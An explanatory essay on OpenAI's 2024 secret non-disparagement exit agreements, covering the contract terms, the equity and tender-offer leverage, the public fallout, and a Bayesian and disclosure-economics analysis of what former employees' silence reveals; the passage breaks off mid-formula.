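# Secret non-disparagement agreements at AI labs and confidentiality about confidentiality

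## What a secret non-disparagement agreement is, and how OpenAI's came to light

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which one side, usually a departing employee, promises not to criticise the other. It is secret when the signer also promises not to reveal that the agreement exists. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign secret, lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, later acknowledged that it had also used secret non-disparagement clauses, though it had not tied them to equity already earned.

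Many companies ask departing employees not to criticize them, and the practice rarely draws attention outside employment law. It drew attention here because of what the companies were building. OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) quotes an OpenAI recruitment page warning that still more capable systems could lead to human extinction. If a company believes that about its own product, the public has a reason to want the opinions of people who helped build it and then left.

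### The contract terms

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal specified information. Its usual purpose, as stated in Cal Poly Pomona's *Non-Disclosure / Confidential Disclosure Agreement*, is to protect proprietary information that one party shares with another. The duty of secrecy can bind one party or both. An engineer might promise not to reveal how an unreleased model is trained. That engineer can still call the company reckless based on news reports or general judgement, as long as the criticism reveals none of the protected information.

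A non-disparagement clause takes that freedom away, because it is a promise not to say negative things about a company, even if they are true or rest on public information. A former employee who read in the press about a safety failure at the company could not post that it had been careless. The definition in IRMI's *nondisparagement clause* covers statements that are false "and/or injurious", and drafters often set no time limit. Truth may not be a defence either. National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses*, a primer for employers, describes a dispute over true statements that someone was "being investigated" for insurance fraud and other crimes, which the court still treated as disparaging and as a basis for liability.

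Some non-disparagement agreements are mutual, meaning the company and the person leaving each promise not to criticise the other. Employers have reason to be wary of these because, as the primer in Mondaq explains, a company that signs one could become liable for a negative remark by anyone on its staff, including people who have never heard of the agreement.

A self-concealing clause is a confidentiality duty that covers the restriction itself. If someone asks a former employee bound by one, "Did you sign anything that stops you criticising them?", the former employee is not allowed to say yes. This doesn't require unusual drafting. If a contract contains both a promise not to disparage and a promise to keep the contract's terms confidential, the second promise covers the first.

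So a person who has left a company and is not speaking freely might be in any of three positions:

1. "I may not tell you the trade secret."
2. "I may not criticise the company, and I may tell you so."
3. "I may not criticise the company, and I may not tell you so."

A former employee who has agreed only to keep trade secrets can still give an honest overall opinion of the company. One who has openly promised not to criticise it can't give that opinion, but can warn people not to read anything into the silence. If the promise itself must be kept secret, the former employee can do neither, and to outsiders looks just like someone who left with no complaints. The dispute over the AI labs is about this last kind of agreement.

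Employees leaving OpenAI had a financial reason to agree to these terms, which involved vested equity, a general release and tender offers. Vested equity is an ownership stake that an employee has already earned under the agreed schedule. With a grant that vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two keeps half. At a start-up this can be worth far more than the salary, and people in the industry think of it as theirs, like wages already paid. A general release is a document in which a leaver gives up legal claims against the employer, such as the right to sue over an unpaid bonus. OpenAI's general release also contained the non-disparagement and confidentiality terms, so it went well beyond the routine waiver a leaver might expect. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for staff and former staff to sell their equity. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any stock exchange,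 so a former employee whom the company excluded from its tender offers might hold equity worth a fortune and have no way to turn it into cash.

Two terms from outside contract law also come up in the debate. Meta-honesty means being at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and fully honest about when one would lie or mislead. A man who would lie to protect a friend in hiding meets the second requirement if he says so whenever anyone asks what he would lie about. Glomarization means refusing to confirm or deny something whether or not there is anything to hide, so that the refusal reveals nothing. It works only as a habit, so a former employee would have to give the same refusal to every question about contracts, even when there is no contract.

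A canary is a public statement that one is not under a secret restriction, so its absence or removal suggests that one is. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, traced the idea to American surveillance orders. Some companies stated on their websites that the government had never forced them to reveal client data. A company that later received a secret order could delete the statement without breaking its duty of silence, and attentive readers would infer that it had received one.

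### April and May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He wrote publicly that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". His exit paperwork included a non-disparagement clause, and he understood from the papers and from OpenAI's messages that he would lose his vested equity if he refused to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak up later mattered more. He told the company that he considered the policy unethical and would not sign, and OpenAI accepted his refusal.

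TIME valued the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo said that it was hard to value, but that it would probably have made up at least 85 per cent or so of his family's net worth. He was prepared to lose it when he refused, but he is not known to have lost it, and OpenAI has since stated that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied, so he remained in the first of the positions above, with secrets to keep but free to criticise.

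His departure attracted modest notice, but the next two drew more attention. On Tuesday 14 May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned within hours of each other (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The two men led its superalignment team, which the company had set up in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI had pledged 20 per cent of its existing computing resources to the team. Sutskever had also been one of the directors who removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and people online had been asking "What did Ilya see?" ever since.

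Neither Sutskever nor Leike explained that Tuesday why he was leaving. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote, "I resigned." Hetzner listed other recent departures, including Kokotajlo, the safety researcher William Saunders, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. People asked whether OpenAI had forced Sutskever and Leike out, whether this was delayed fallout from the November affair, or whether they were protesting against some secret project. The people who might have known did not say, and Saunders, who had left in February, had replied "no comment" when asked why.

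On Friday 17 May Leike explained his resignation, saying that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The same day, Piper reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's off-boarding agreement. It forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the NDA existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

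Piper offered this as the "very clear reason" why no one who had worked at OpenAI was talking. It is a good explanation for why many former employees stayed silent for a long time, but a weaker one for Leike's silence, which had prompted the speculation, because he was silent for three days and then criticized sharply in public.

A secret non-disparagement agreement binds only the people who sign it. Every departing employee who signed OpenAI's also agreed to keep its terms secret, but Kokotajlo refused, so he could publicly confirm that the agreement existed. Such an agreement is most likely to stay secret when everyone signs, and the threat to vested equity made refusing very expensive.

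OpenAI first responded after publication, when a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a policy change. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On Saturday 18 May, Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". Altman said the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He called the episode "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai", in a post that Pixel Envy reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

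On Wednesday 22 May, Piper published a second story in Vox, with leaked company documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. Senior executives, including Altman, had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk, which Gizmodo took as a sign that he did know. That evening OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the promise was mutual. It then sent letters to former staff.

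### Former employees as witnesses

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter explaining why this should matter to outsiders. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that the companies held a great deal of non-public information about their systems' capabilities, the effectiveness of their safeguards and the size of the risks. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight of the companies, the signatories wrote, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because it centres on illegal conduct, and many of the risks broke no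 law. They first asked the companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risk, and to stop using vested equity to punish such criticism. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

In September 2024, seven months after leaving OpenAI, William Saunders testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods OpenAI had security holes that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. At the time, OpenAI was telling the public that it took security seriously. This is one man's account of a company he had lost faith in, but an outsider reading OpenAI's public statements could not have known there was anything to dispute.

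Some former employees go on to jobs where their judgement of AI companies carries official or semi-official weight. The LessWrong post on canaries listed former OpenAI staff and their later jobs. The list included Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Both institutes were government bodies responsible for assessing advanced AI. The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreements, of whom five had by then publicly reported being released from them.

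That list recorded where people had worked, but its compilers could not see what each person had signed. They soon removed three people in policy and evaluation posts who reported that they had never signed. Beth Barnes, who was head of research at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, confirmed in a comment under the post that she had signed the release with its hidden clause when she left OpenAI. The company had recently told her that it would free her from the non-disparagement term. She added that she had always assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions.

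It is debatable how much a hidden promise matters in such a job. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher and a signatory of the June letter, doubted that people in these jobs had felt constrained in their official work. He pointed out that people who evaluate AI companies already avoid disparaging any of them in public so as not to look partisan. Another commenter agreed that this is usually true, but saw a problem in the rare case when an evaluator feels that events compel a strong public judgement about one company and has a personal incentive to stay quiet that nobody else knows about. Hilton agreed and conceded that he had overstated his point.

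## How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI employees agreed to the exit terms in two steps, often years apart. They first agreed, when accepting equity, to sign a "general release" at the end of their employment. They received the text of that release only when they left, and those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned in between.

### The 60-day line in the equity documents

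OpenAI staff held profit participation units, not ordinary shares, through holding companies called Aestas. The units entitle their owners to part of any future profits. Business Insider reported a base salary of $300,000 and a yearly grant of about $500,000 in units, so someone who stayed for a few years could have most of their earnings tied up in units.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April of that year, contains the rules for the units. A quarter of a grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest vested monthly over the next three years, which is an ordinary start-up schedule. A leaver also had 60 days to sign a general release of claims covering everything up to the departure. If the leaver missed the deadline, the company would treat the units as "cancelled and reduced to zero" from the day of departure. Unvested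 units lapsed anyway under a different provision, so this rule could cancel only vested units.

The provision did not set out the wording of the release, so someone who noticed it on joining would probably have expected a routine waiver. But it required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which meant OpenAI could reject a plain waiver drafted by a leaver's lawyer. The release could not reduce a leaver's rights to indemnification, to certain overdue payments, or "in respect of actions or omissions" after the departure. A lawyer might argue that the last of these limits protects future speech, but it reads more naturally as preserving claims over things the company does later.

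Sam Altman signed the agreement three times, once for the company's manager and twice for the members, as chief executive of their "attorney-in-fact", a party authorized to sign for someone else. He later denied having known about the cancellation provision.

Employees who resigned received a letter. In the papers that OpenAI (2024) prepared for one leaver that year, most of the letter covers routine details of final pay, health insurance, key cards and unfiled expenses. Among these items is a sentence requiring the leaver to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". The letter also declared the leaver a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company, which started the 60-day period. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, listed there as general counsel, signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release, according to Vox.

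### What the release contained

A contract normally requires each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration. In the release, OpenAI's consideration was that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". There was no severance pay. According to the next paragraph, the equity was the only monetary consideration, so departing employees were signing in exchange for something they had already earned. Piper wrote in Vox that when she read this, she knew OpenAI had crossed a line that many people in the industry consider close to sacred. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer she consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

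In the release, the departing employee gave up claims for unpaid bonuses, discrimination, fraud, defamation, retaliation and much else, including claims they did not yet know about. It exempted claims that the law does not allow people to waive. An employee would have expected these terms in a routine waiver, and they ran for several pages before the other promises began. Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of these agreements, thought some signers might never have noticed the non-disparagement clause.

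In paragraph 10, the confidentiality clause, the leaver promised to keep "the terms and monetary settlement amount of this Agreement completely confidential" permanently. The leaver could tell a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser, a spouse or partner, parents and children, but not siblings, friends or future employers. The leaver had to warn anyone they told that the information was confidential, and was liable if, for example, their father then mentioned it to a neighbour.

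In paragraph 14 the departing employee agreed, with no end date, not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, its staff or its investors. Defamation and libel already cover damaging falsehoods, so "disparaging" and "derogatory" most plausibly extend the ban to true statements. The only qualification was that the statement had to be made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee could argue that a sober warning about safety was calculated to prevent an accident, and that any harm to OpenAI's reputation was a side effect. OpenAI could reply that accusing a company of recklessness harms its reputation whatever the motive.

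The same paragraph contains the non-interference clause, a promise "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" groups that include employees, suppliers and investors.

Paragraph 11 set the penalties for breaking these promises. A departing employee who broke them accepted "liability for all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could also recover the vested equity and its legal fees. Employees who refused to sign could lose their equity, but those who signed could still lose it by speaking at any time in the rest of their lives.

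*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that one critical blog post might in principle cost a former employee more than everything they owned. Hilton argued in a comment under the piece that enforcing such an agreement would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, so its main effect depended on how constrained each signer felt. Both can be right, since a person can think a lawsuit very unlikely and still keep quiet because losing one would ruin them.

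The release restricted what former employees could tell journalists, colleagues and the public. It did not stop them from giving information to a government agency, taking part in an investigation or exercising labour rights that an employee cannot sign away.

### Could a signer admit to being bound?

The confidentiality clause covers the agreement's terms and the settlement amount. It does not mention the agreement's existence, so it is unclear whether the clause stopped people from revealing that they were bound.

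On LessWrong, in *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, someone put the question directly to a former employee. Suppose someone who has signed OpenAI's release wants to answer honestly. "Yes, and I have promised not to criticise the company" reveals a term of the agreement. "There is an agreement but I can't discuss it" is more careful, but it reveals the duty of confidentiality, which is itself a term. "I signed a general release" comes closest to being safe, because taken literally it discloses only that a document exists. A listener who thinks of a general release as a routine waiver would learn nothing useful from it. But the signer has promised not to disclose the terms "directly or indirectly", so even this answer is risky if the listener has seen OpenAI's standard form and can infer the terms.

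Paragraph 12 made disclosure riskier because it listed "contract provisions", alongside trade secrets and computer programs, as proprietary information that a departing employee had to protect. The employee also promised not to disclose anything relating to that information.

Piper's first story made a stronger claim, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog: "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." The wording of paragraph 10 supports a slightly weaker claim. A signer could perhaps acknowledge having an exit agreement, as long as they revealed nothing about its contents. The difference hardly matters to an outsider trying to find out whether someone was free to speak.

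At least one signer read the duty just as strictly. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee wrote that they had worked at OpenAI in 2017, and so had signed an earlier version. When OpenAI emailed to cancel the non-disparagement promise, this person wanted to say so in public, then realised that they were still bound not to acknowledge that the promise had ever existed. They said nothing until they had asked the human resources department for permission and received it. The commenter allowed that this might have been unusually cautious, but they had good reason to follow the duty as OpenAI had written it.

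### The dispute over non-interference

People who read the published release disagreed most about the non-interference clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* took it to bar a former employee from any action that might damage OpenAI's finances, on the understanding that "interference" in contracts means anything that disrupts or impairs a business. The clause also listed so many groups (current and prospective employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors and investors) that the paper assumed it covered essentially every effect on the business, including a fall in the company's valuation. If so, a former employee who now worked on AI policy might break the agreement by recommending a regulation that made OpenAI less valuable, even without criticizing the company.

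Hilton thought this was badly wrong. He read the clause as only prohibiting former employees from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves, for instance by luring away its engineers or suppliers. The writers added a note on 1 June 2024 reporting his objection. They wrote that they were not lawyers and were not confident that he was mistaken.

The release gives Hilton some support. Paragraph 11 lists the obligations that a leaver could breach, and it includes "non-solicitation", the usual term for a promise not to poach staff or business contacts, but not non-interference. No other sentence in the numbered paragraphs looks like a non-solicitation clause, so the drafters probably meant this one. OpenAI's later emails releasing people from their promises also used the word "non-solicitation". But the list also includes a "non-competition" obligation that the numbered paragraphs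 never set out, so the drafting was careless and the labels are only moderate evidence.

The narrower reading seems more likely to be right, but a leaver could not count on it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the side that wrote it, but paragraph 22 weakened that protection because the leaver agreed that the contract would not be interpreted strictly for or against either party. The non-disparagement clause already covered much of what the broad reading would forbid, such as publicly warning investors that OpenAI was reckless. The two readings differ mainly over actions that hurt the company without disparaging it, which are common in regulation and safety testing.

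### Seven days to decide

The departure letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release, but the release that came with it became void if it wasn't signed within seven days. Under the letter, an employee who let it expire still had more than seven weeks to sign another release that OpenAI found acceptable. OpenAI had not promised to send another, however, so the employee was relying on the company's goodwill to keep equity that might be worth millions.

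Piper found the seven-day limit in two cases she reviewed for Vox. When one employee asked for another week to go through the papers, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, a representative answered that refusing to sign could affect the employee's equity, that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book". The company did not mention the 60 days in either reply, as quoted by Vox.

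A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer, explain an unusual equity structure and get advice on a long contract. Yet departing employees who signed declared that they had acted "without any duress or undue influence", and that they had either used a lawyer of their own choice or "elected not to retain legal counsel". Anyone who signed after failing to find a lawyer in time would be stating that they had chosen not to use one.

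A departing employee would have had trouble relying on a manager's assurance that OpenAI would never use the non-disparagement clause against fair criticism, because in paragraph 16 of the release both sides declared that they had not relied on any statement outside the written contract.

### Tender offers and buy-backs

Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One man declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed the threat, warning in later papers that if he did not sign the release, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He could keep his units, but he would have no way to sell them.

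OpenAI had given itself the power to do this in the Aestas agreement. The company's manager, an OpenAI entity that Altman signed for, decided when to hold a tender offer, the price, how many units people could sell, and who could take part. Outside a tender offer, holders needed the company's consent to transfer units. Members couldn't rely on profits instead, because OpenAI warned them on the first page that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. Beth Barnes of METR wrote that she would have sold her equity sooner but that chances to sell were only occasional. OpenAI did not let her donate it or give it to another employee while she waited.

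CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described how OpenAI had used its control over equity sales. The company had held three tender offers, in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees usually sold months after current staff. In at least two of the offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined a competitor were excluded from the tender offers and had to sell through separate transactions that OpenAI arranged.

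In an internal document, OpenAI said that handling former staff separately avoided delays for current staff and let the company see how much current staff wanted to sell before it committed to terms for everyone else. It also said that the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in a tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced deals with Microsoft, and that it did not want people at rival firms to see this. These are sensible reasons for holding separate rounds, but they don't explain why someone should lose the chance to sell for refusing to sign a release.

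Signing did not guarantee a place either, because a leaver also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", which left the company to judge whether they had. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they buy back equity, and that OpenAI was far from the only one to take a hard line. Such discretion was fairly normal, but it was unusual to use it to obtain a secret, lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

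Two other provisions in the agreement worried former employees. One let OpenAI buy a leaver's units "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" for their fair market value, whether or not the leaver wanted to sell. Former employees told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to send the US tax authority a document putting the fair market value of the grant at $0. They asked OpenAI whether it could use that figure to take their equity for nothing. That would have been hard to defend, since the value on the day of a grant may not hold years later, and buyers in OpenAI's own tender offers had paid for such units. OpenAI answered that it had never required anyone to sell at $0. Still, leavers would have found it difficult to challenge a low valuation, because they had no right to see the company's books. They could pay an outside accounting firm to review the accounts, but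 the firm could tell them only whether they had received the payments due to them.

The other provision let the company reduce a person's vested units to zero if it had removed them from the holding company on certain grounds. One ground was a good-faith decision by the company that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, which could cover a great deal. Vox summarised the provision as a power over any employee OpenAI fired, but the text limits it to people removed on those grounds.

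### Why OpenAI could truthfully deny taking equity back

OpenAI told former staff on 23 May 2024 that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. No known case contradicts the claim that it had not canceled any. But this tells us little about how much pressure people were under, because OpenAI had no need to cancel the units of people who signed under threat of losing them, and it could bar those who refused from selling their units without canceling them.

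The company may never have carried out the tender threat either. In June 2024 a spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" former employees had been able to sell at the same price in the past, whatever they had signed on leaving. That is reassuring about the past if "eligible" meant nearly everyone, but OpenAI decided who was eligible. One former employee had asked the company in late May whether, and under what circumstances, it would exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and had not received an answer. Later in June OpenAI told staff it had changed its policy so that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers, as Fortune (2024) recounted when the company held another round that winter.

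### An illustrative case

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI in early 2024 with $2 million in vested units, about four years of grants at the rate Business Insider reported, ignoring any change in their value. She has seven days to sign the exit papers and no lawyer. She thinks the company is careless about safety and might want to say so one day.

| | She signs | She refuses and OpenAI cancels her units | She refuses and OpenAI bars her from tender offers |
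|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Keeps $2 million | Loses all of them | Keeps $2 million on paper |
| Cash | Can sell when OpenAI lets her take part | None | None, unless OpenAI relents or another way to sell appears |
| Public criticism | Risks her equity and unlimited damages | Free to criticise, but must keep trade secrets | Free to criticise, but must keep trade secrets |
| Telling people where she stands | May not reveal the promise | May say that she is free | May say that she is free |

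If she signs and OpenAI invites her to the next round, she could sell everything at once, because her holding is within the $2 million limit for former employees. If she refuses and thinks there is a one in ten chance that OpenAI will cancel her units, her expected loss is $200,000. At even odds, it is $1 million. A tender ban might cost her less than cancellation, since OpenAI could go public or lift the ban, but until then she couldn't sell her units to pay a mortgage.

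OpenAI says it never cancelled a former employee's equity. A departing employee who knew that might have refused to sign. But most of the people who could have told her how OpenAI treated leavers had signed the same promise of secrecy, and company representatives were telling employees that refusing could affect their equity. She would have had a week to estimate the risk from the contract's alarming wording.

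She does not need the right to criticise OpenAI now, and she may never use it. She would lose it for certain and at once, but the loss would not affect her this month, so it is easy to accept when the alternative is possibly losing $2 million. Many people in her position would sign even if they disliked the terms and doubted that OpenAI would ever enforce them.

Not every signer made this calculation. Barnes wrote that she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. The threat to their equity therefore can't explain why people like her signed.

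### Leavers with no equity at stake

The pressure also could not work on people who had no units. Kwon acknowledged in an internal message that the cancellation provision dated from 2019. Before that year OpenAI was only a non-profit, but according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, it had been asking departing employees for lifelong non-disparagement promises since at least 2017. The former employee who later asked for permission to speak was one of these employees. This person had no equity, and their exit agreement did not threaten to take any.

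Employees who left within a year of receiving their first grant had no vested units to lose either. One commenter under the post left OpenAI before then and reported never having been under a non-disparagement agreement. Piper, who joined the discussion, thought there was some reason to believe that OpenAI had at times not asked everyone to sign. A list of former staff therefore includes people who signed under threat of losing valuable equity, people who signed with no equity at stake, and people who never received the papers.

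## What outsiders can infer from silence when the restriction is hidden

By early 2024 hundreds of people had left OpenAI, and hardly any were criticising it in public. Outsiders who had never heard of the exit agreements took the silence as a mildly good sign, because they assumed someone would have spoken up if something were badly wrong. The strength of that inference depends on why people are quiet, and a simple probability calculation shows how badly it can fail.

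### Twenty silent leavers

Bayes' rule gives the way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Let H be the claim "the lab has a serious problem that leavers noticed", and let S be the fact that no leaver has spoken. Then

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

Here P(H) is the observer's belief that the problem exists before considering the silence, P(S | H) is the chance of complete silence if the problem exists, and P(S | not H) is the chance of complete silence if it doesn't. If silence is almost as likely with a problem as without one, it should hardly change the observer's belief.

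Suppose twenty people have left a lab and all of them have stayed silent. An observer starts with a 50 per cent probability that the lab has a problem (H). If there is a problem, each leaver who is free to speak does so with probability 0.2. If there isn't, none of them speaks. These numbers are invented, but 0.2 is low enough to allow for people who stay silent out of shyness, loyalty or the wish to get on with a new job.

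An observer who thinks all twenty leavers are free to speak will assume that each would stay silent about a real problem with probability 0.8. The chance that all twenty would stay silent is then 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. If there is no problem, they are certain to stay silent. The observer's belief that there is a problem therefore falls from 50 per cent to 0.0115 / 1.0115, or about 1 per cent. One leaver's silence would have lowered it only to 44 per cent, but the silence of all twenty looks like strong evidence that there is no problem.

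Now suppose the observer knows that the lab asks leavers to sign secret non-disparagement agreements, and that each leaver is bound with probability 0.9. If there is a problem, a given leaver stays silent with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. All twenty stay silent with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the observer's belief that there is a problem falls only to about 40 per cent.

Most people are in neither position. They may have heard of such agreements, and would give a 5 per cent chance that this lab uses them. For them the chance of twenty silences, given a problem, is 0.05 × 0.67 + 0.95 × 0.0115, or about 0.044, and they end up putting the chance of a problem near 4 per cent. The silence should also raise their belief that the lab uses secret agreements, but only from 5 to about 8 per cent. The rise is small because a lab with no problem and no such agreements would produce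 the same silence, and they thought that lab much more likely from the start.

Finally, suppose the restrictions are public and everyone knows that 18 of the 20 people are bound. The silence of those 18 is then no evidence either way. The other two are free to speak. If there is a problem, the probability that both stay silent is 0.8² = 0.64, so the observer ends up putting the probability of a problem at about 39 per cent.

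| What the observer believes about the leavers | Chance of twenty silences if there is a problem | Belief in the problem afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All are free | 1.2% | 1% |
| 5% chance that the lab has a secret scheme, otherwise all are free | 4.4% | 4% |
| There is a scheme, and each is bound with probability 0.9 | 67% | 40% |
| 18 are bound and two are free, and everyone knows which | 64% | 39% |

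The last two rows are almost the same, so an observer who knows about the scheme loses little by not knowing who signed, but one who has never heard of it loses a great deal. When the restriction is open, the observer knows that eighteen opinions are missing, and their belief stays close to where it began. An observer who doesn't know about the restriction is falsely reassured, because they count those eighteen people as having nothing serious to complain about.

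If all leavers were free to speak, twenty leavers would all stay silent at only about one in 87 labs with a serious problem, so the observer would be right to put the chance of a problem at 1 per cent. Under the scheme, they would all stay silent at two out of three such labs. An observer who didn't know about the agreements would be 99 per cent sure that each quiet lab was fine, when 40 per cent of them had a serious problem.

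If someone then reveals the scheme, an observer who had thought it 5 per cent likely to exist should raise their estimate that the lab has safety problems from 4 per cent to 40, although nobody has alleged anything about how the lab handles safety. Readers of Piper's first story were in roughly this position. The calculation assumes that labs with problems are no more likely than others to use such agreements. If they are more likely to, the estimate should rise above 40 per cent. There is some reason not to go much higher for OpenAI, because it was already asking for these promises as a non-profit, which looks more like legal habit than a response to a particular danger.

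The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If a free leaver would speak up about a problem with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2, an observer who thinks all the leavers are free lowers the estimated chance of a problem only to 26 per cent, and one who knows of the scheme lowers it to 47 per cent. If that probability stays at 0.2 but disgruntled leavers attack a sound lab with probability 0.05, the two observers' estimates are 3 and 42 per cent, respectively.

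The assumption that leavers decide independently is the most likely to be wrong. Former colleagues talk to each other, and may all be waiting for someone else to speak first. In the extreme case where twenty people act as one, their silence is no stronger evidence than one person's. Even an observer who thinks they are free to speak should then move his or her estimate no further than 44 per cent. Hidden agreements do the most damage where silence would otherwise have been good evidence.

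### Why a seller's secrecy unravels, and when it does not

Since about 1980, economists have studied a related problem in which a seller knows how good a product is and may keep quiet about it, but may not lie. In the early models, sellers of bad products could not pass for average by saying nothing.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and that the seller has counted them. The seller may put any true statement on the label, or none. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by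 stating the true number.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, uses students' grades to illustrate what economists call unravelling. Grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The average among the silent is then 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the silent drops to 2.45, which gives students between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to do the same. This continues until silence implies the lowest average, 2.0.

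Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can show or withhold each of several pieces of data. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he will withhold something only if that leaves the buyer with an opinion at least as high as the full truth would produce. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealment. Milgrom described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

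This argument works only if the buyer knows that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom explicitly assumed that the buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that one could drop this assumption by letting the number of pieces of data vary in a way the buyer can't verify, but he did not work out that case.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold news that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of his explanations is that a manager may have no news and be unable to prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea. Investors who hear nothing don't know whether the manager has no news or is hiding bad news, so they give silence what Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of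 Duke lecture slides, calls the "benefit of doubt". Managers with bad news take advantage of this by staying silent, and only the better news comes out. Jung and Kwon added that investors can sometimes detect the withholding later. If bad news arrives from elsewhere and managers then produce information showing that things are less bad than feared, they had evidently been withholding that information.

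A simple case shows how much a sender can hide. Let the value of the information be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let q be the probability that the sender has nothing to disclose. A sender who has information reveals it if its value is above some threshold T. The silent senders are then a mixture. Some have nothing to disclose, and their average value is ½. The others have values below T, and average T/2. The receiver's estimate of a silent sender is therefore

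[q × ½ + (1 − q) × T × T/2] / [q + (1 − q) × T]

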